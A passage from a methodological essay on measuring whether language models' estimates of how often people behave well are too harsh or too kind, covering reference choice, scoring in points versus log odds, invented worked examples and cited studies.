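A questionnaire on Machiavellianism, the view that manipulation works better than morality, is more relevant. All five models again did worse than an even spread (−9 to −33). Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training makes it hard for models to imitate people with views that developers discourage. If so, the models probably underestimated how many people agree with such statements, but we can't confirm this from the scores. The respondents were also volunteers on a personality-test website, and people who choose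 to take a test of Machiavellianism may be more Machiavellian than most.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests how well language models predict the way people treat an opponent. It compares 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. In games played only once, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons. It also tended to predict better in the opening round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, before players had anything to reward or retaliate for.

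Their explanation is that post-training shifts predictions towards conduct people approve of, such as fairness and cooperation, and away from bluffing and revenge. That would make a model's predictions about repeated games too kind. But in the one-off games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The equilibrium is for both to betray, so a prediction closer to it would be less kind. The correlations don't show whether a model's predictions are too kind or too harsh.

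### What a shift during post-training shows

A base model and its post-trained version were trained on the same pre-training text. If the model's view of people shifts consistently during post-training, that is evidence that slanted pre-training text is not the only cause of the view. One example is the Llama model that scored lower on three beliefs about the world after post-training, if its base model had a view to begin with.

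The text may still matter, because a base model can continue a document in the voice of a cynical columnist or a grateful patient. Post-training may make one of these voices the default without adding anything new.

A model's answers may also appear shifted because they vary less than people's. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that general-purpose models tend to underestimate how much people's responses differ. A model that exaggerates what most people do would look too kind on questions about good acts that are common, and cynical on questions about good acts that are rare.

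Nor does a shift show which version is right, because

error after post-training = error before + shift

Suppose a base model estimates that 60 people in 100 would return a lost umbrella, and its post-trained version estimates 45. The shift is −15 points whatever people really do, but the errors depend on the reference value:

| People who return it (%) | Base model's error | Post-trained model's error |
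|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | −15 |
| 45 | +15 | 0 |
| 30 | +30 | +15 |

Post-training made the model cynical if the true figure is 60. If it is 45 or 30, the model was too optimistic before post-training, which corrected some or all of the error.

Running the coverage test on both versions would show more about what post-training changed. If k stayed the same and a rose, post-training would have given the model a darker view of people in general without changing how much coverage affects that view. If k fell, post-training would have taught the model to correct for some of the slant. The Olmo models would suit this test well because their developers publish the training text, so researchers could count the reports of each act in it.

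## How the verdict changes with the reference chosen

A signed error depends on the reference value as much as on the model's estimate, so two researchers who use different references can reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

Suppose a model expects 45 per cent of lost wallets to come back to their owners. The public's average guess is 30 per cent, and in a field experiment with 600 wallets in the same country, 60 per cent come back. (All these figures are invented.) The two signed errors are:

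- against the public: 45 − 30 = +15
- against conduct: 45 − 60 = −15

The model's estimate of how many people return a wallet is 15 points too generous compared with public opinion and 15 points too harsh compared with conduct. Only the comparison with conduct measures a mistake about wallets. The comparison with public opinion shows that the model's estimate is higher than the public's, which is itself 30 points too low. If a poll found that 90 per cent of people say they would return a wallet, the model's estimate would be 45 points too harsh by that standard.

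The experiment's margin of error is about 4 points either way, so chance can't explain the model's error of −15 points. On this evidence, the model is too pessimistic about lost wallets in that country.

### Percentage points or log odds

For rare crimes, as noted earlier, an estimate can be only a few points off and still be ten times the true rate. Log odds allow for this:

log odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

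Here p is a share between 0 and 1. A share of 50 per cent has log odds of 0, 60 per cent has +0.41, 45 per cent has −0.20 and 30 per cent has −0.85. On this scale, the wallet errors are +0.65 against the public and −0.61 against conduct. Changing the scale never reverses the sign of an individual error, and it has little effect on the errors' relative sizes when the shares are near 50 per cent.

The choice between percentage points and log odds matters a great deal for rare crimes. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of adults commit a serious assault in a year and a model estimates 5 per cent. For the share who commit none, its signed error is 95 − 99.5 = −4.5 points, less than a third of the wallet error. In log odds it is 2.94 − 5.29 = −2.35, almost four times the wallet error. A simple ratio also reveals the exaggeration, but only if one counts attackers. The model's estimate is ten times too high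 for attackers and only about 5 per cent too low for everybody else. The log-odds error is the same size whichever group one counts.

Forecasters have a similar problem with the Brier score, a common measure based on the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 10, for which a forecast of zero scores better, on average, than a forecast of 1 in 4. Zero beats any forecast that is more than twice the true probability, according to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021). A model that claimed nobody commits assault would therefore beat one that estimated 1.1 per cent when the truth was 0.5 per cent. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event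 occurs. This makes it better suited to rare events, according to *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022).

The Brier score can't replace a signed error because it treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. Hu and colleagues' score does the same.

Percentage points are better when the number of people affected matters. If the estimate is ten murderers per million people and the true figure is one, the log-odds error is about 2.3, as large as the error for assault, but the difference is only nine people per million. Log odds are also infinite for an estimate of exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Researchers can make such answers less likely by asking for a number out of 100,000, and should decide in advance how to treat any that still occur.

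### Six acts and their verdicts

The next table extends the invented example to six acts in one country over one year. Each figure is the share of people who behave well, so for bad acts it is the share who don't commit them. The estimate for assault is now 3 per cent instead of 5.

| Good conduct | Reference | Reference value and interval (%) | Model (%) | Error in points | Error in log odds | Verdict |
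|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | Field experiment | 60 (56 to 64) | 45 | −15 | −0.61 | Too harsh |
| Giving blood | Donation records | 4 (3 to 5) | 8 | +4 | +0.74 | Too kind |
| Fostering a child | Official register | 0.3 (0.2 to 0.4) | 2 | +1.7 | +1.91 | Too kind |
| Declaring all cash income | Random audits | 65 (50 to 69) | 55 | −10 | −0.42 | Undecided |
| Not shoplifting | Randomised response | 90 (75 to 95) | 80 | −10 | −0.81 | Undecided |
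| Committing no serious assault | Victim survey, adjusted to count offenders | 99.5 (99.0 to 99.8) | 97 | −2.5 | −1.82 | Too harsh |

The verdict is "too harsh" if the model's estimate is below the interval, "too kind" if it is above, and "undecided" if it is inside. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026) similarly classifies Americans' estimates of racial diversity as over, under or correct, with a buffer around the census figure.

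The intervals have to account for known flaws in the measures as well as sampling error. Auditors miss some hidden cash, so the true share of people who declare everything could be well below 65 per cent but is unlikely to be much above it. The interval for shoplifting also extends further down than up, because even randomised response missed about half of the known cases of benefit fraud.

When an act is rare, even a small error rate can make the reference figure much too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) considers online posts of which 0.1 per cent break a rule, checked by a program that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 posts, 100 break the rule and the program wrongly flags about 100 others, so about half of the flagged posts are harmless. In a survey, a few respondents who misdate an old assault as recent could inflate the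 measured rate in the same way.

The model's estimate is uncertain too. If other wordings of the wallet question produced answers from 38 to 58 per cent, that verdict should also be "undecided", because 58 is inside the interval. Researchers often neglect such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

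### How the choice of acts changes the total

| Acts included | Average error in points | Average error in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| All six | −5.3 | −0.17 |
| Only the three bad acts (hiding income, shoplifting, assault) | −7.5 | −1.02 |
| Only the three good acts (wallets, blood, fostering) | −3.1 | +0.68 |

A researcher who asked only about bad acts would find the model clearly too harsh on either scale. With only the good acts, the verdict depends on the scale, because the wallet has the most influence on the average in percentage points and fostering has the most in log odds.

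The country matters just as much. Suppose the model gives the same six estimates for a second country, where 30 per cent of wallets come back, 45 per cent of people declare all their cash income, 80 per cent don't shoplift and the other figures are unchanged. Its average error there is +4.7 points. The average error across both countries is −0.3 points, which looks almost perfect, although the model is wrong about most of the acts in each country and its estimates don't reflect any of the differences between them.

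Bad acts on such lists tend to be rare, and rare things are easy to overestimate, partly because errors near the end of a scale have more room in one direction. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) explains this for judgments of confidence. If 0.5 per cent of people commit assault, an estimate of that share can be at most half a percentage point too low but up to 99.5 points too high.

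People who are unsure also move their estimates towards a typical value. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, describe this with a formula:

log odds of the estimate = γ × log odds of the truth + (1 − γ) × log odds of a typical share

The weight γ is 1 for someone who relies entirely on what they know about the question, and lower for someone less certain. The paper tested the formula on a poll in which people in 14 countries estimated figures such as the share of immigrants or Christians. For 95 of 98 items, people overestimated small shares and underestimated large ones. Allowing for this pattern cut the typical error from 17 points to 6, and for 43 items the remaining error was in the opposite direction from the original.

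In *Quirks of cognition*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries, including estimates of how many Americans own a washing machine. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) note in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals* that people even overestimate the size of a minority of blue marbles among red ones. Overestimating the size of a small group or the frequency of a rare crime is therefore not by itself evidence of hostility.

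If the model in the example behaves in this way, with γ at 0.6 and a typical share of 50 per cent, the formula predicts that it will put serious assault at about 4 per cent. Its actual estimate of 3 per cent is wrong, but no darker than an unbiased judge this unsure would give. For the wallet, the formula predicts 56 per cent, so the estimate of 45 is still 11 points below the prediction and needs another explanation. Researchers could estimate γ for a real model from neutral questions about passports and washing machines.

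Uncertainty may not explain the whole pattern, even in people. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that rare groups also attract attention. When 45 per cent of the faces in their experiments were Black, participants' average estimates exceeded 50 per cent. Shifting uncertain estimates towards a typical minority share can't produce that result. Heavy news coverage could have a similar effect on a language model, so researchers would have to test for it separately.

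### Matching the question to the reference

Suppose a researcher asks a model how many British supermarket cashiers in 2025 would keep a 20-pound note that a customer had dropped, if nobody was watching. The reference should match the question in five respects:

| What should match | An unsuitable reference | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Cashiers who give too little change | Some do so by accident, so dishonesty looks too common |
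| Population | University students who find a note | Students may be more or less honest than cashiers |
| Stakes | Cashiers who find a one-pound coin | People may keep a coin more readily than a note, or less |
| Chance of being caught | Cashiers who know that a camera is on them | They may behave better, so an accurate model looks cynical |
| Period | Cashiers who have ever kept a customer's money | More will have done so over a career, so an accurate model looks naive |

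If the question is about people in general, the reference should also be about people in general. The psychologist Lee Jussim makes this point about stereotypes, arguing that one can't judge a belief about a population by the characteristics of an individual. For example, one dishonest cashier doesn't refute the claim that most cashiers are honest.

Where researchers have measured both conduct and opinion, they should use conduct to decide whether the model is right. Opinion is still the right reference if the question was what people think of cashiers. If the only available study of conduct matches the question poorly, researchers can widen the interval or leave the act out. Replacing the study with an opinion poll, however precise, would answer a different question.

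Motives need a separate score. A model might underestimate by 15 points the share of cashiers who return the note, and overestimate by 15 points the share of those who would still return it with no hope of a reward. Its average error would be zero, although it was cynical about conduct and naive about motives. Bean and colleagues also recommend that benchmarks measure the components of a complex trait separately.

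### Whether any list of acts can be neutral

One objection to an overall score is that no list of acts represents human nature. If each act counted as often as people perform it, the score would depend mostly on small courtesies, whereas if acts counted by the harm they do, it would depend mostly on murder and war. Each list would give a different total, and we can't tell from the facts about people which list is right.

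Psychologists have had a similar dispute about overconfidence. People tend to be too sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions. Critics replied that researchers had chosen too many difficult or misleading questions, as Koriat (2017) recounts. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people judge their own knowledge well if the questions are a representative sample from a stated class, such as comparisons between German cities. Others objected that representative questions were just easier, but Juslin and colleagues found in a review of the data that difficulty didn't explain the whole difference in overconfidence.

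The same remedy works for conduct if the class is narrow enough. A researcher could list every kind of offence in a country's victim survey, or every kind of favour that people record in a month of diaries, and draw questions from that list at random. The result would support a verdict about those offences or favours. But nobody has a list of all human conduct, so the objection still holds against a single score for "human nature".

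Scores for different acts may still have something in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) discusses how to tell whether several tests measure one trait. Their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on unrelated tests. To check this for cynicism, researchers could ask many models about wallets, tax and assault, as well as passports and washing machines. If a model's errors about wallets predicted its errors about tax much better than its errors about passports, there would be some reason to think it has a general view of people. Otherwise, the average score would mostly measure the model's knowledge of such statistics.

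Researchers can also calculate the total for several reasonable lists. If a model is too harsh on all of them, the verdict doesn't depend on which one is chosen. The model in the example isn't too harsh on every list when measured in log odds, so only the verdicts on individual acts are defensible.

### Whether the cost of mistakes should count

Another objection is that signed errors count misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion as equally bad, although they harm different people. A pensioner who trusts a swindler loses her savings, while an honest caller she wrongly suspects loses a few minutes. On this view, a model that advises pensioners should expect the worst. But when an employer wrongly suspects a worker of theft, the worker may lose a job.

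In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume endorsed designing governments on the maxim that "every man must be supposed a knave", though he added that the maxim is "false in fact". According to The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended this policy by arguing that even a few acts of knavery by politicians can do great harm. One can follow the maxim when writing a constitution and still estimate accurately how many politicians are knaves.

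Hume also gave a factual reason for it. He thought people were less honest in public life than in private, because their own party will approve of whatever serves its interest. If he was right, a model should expect politicians to be less honest than neighbours, and that expectation wouldn't be cynical when measured against a reference for politicians.

Building caution into the estimate causes trouble because users may then count the cost of mistakes twice. Suppose a shop lets customers pay later. It gains 10 pounds from each one who pays and loses 40 on each one who doesn't, so it breaks even if 80 per cent pay. In fact 90 per cent would, and for every 100 customers the shop would make

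90 × 10 − 10 × 40 = 500 pounds

If a model lowered its estimate from 90 to 75 per cent to be safe, the shop would refuse everybody. The shop would lose the 500 pounds, and 90 honest customers would go without credit, even though the shop's calculation had already allowed for the losses.

The harm each kind of error does can still matter when someone chooses between models. In the table of six acts, the errors in the kind direction add up to 5.7 points and those in the harsh direction to 37.5. Someone who considered a point of excessive kindness more than about 6.6 times as bad as a point of excessive harshness would therefore worry more about the kind errors. But these weights depend on the act and the user. For example, a blood service that relied on the model's estimate would expect twice as many donors as it gets, which could leave hospitals short of blood.
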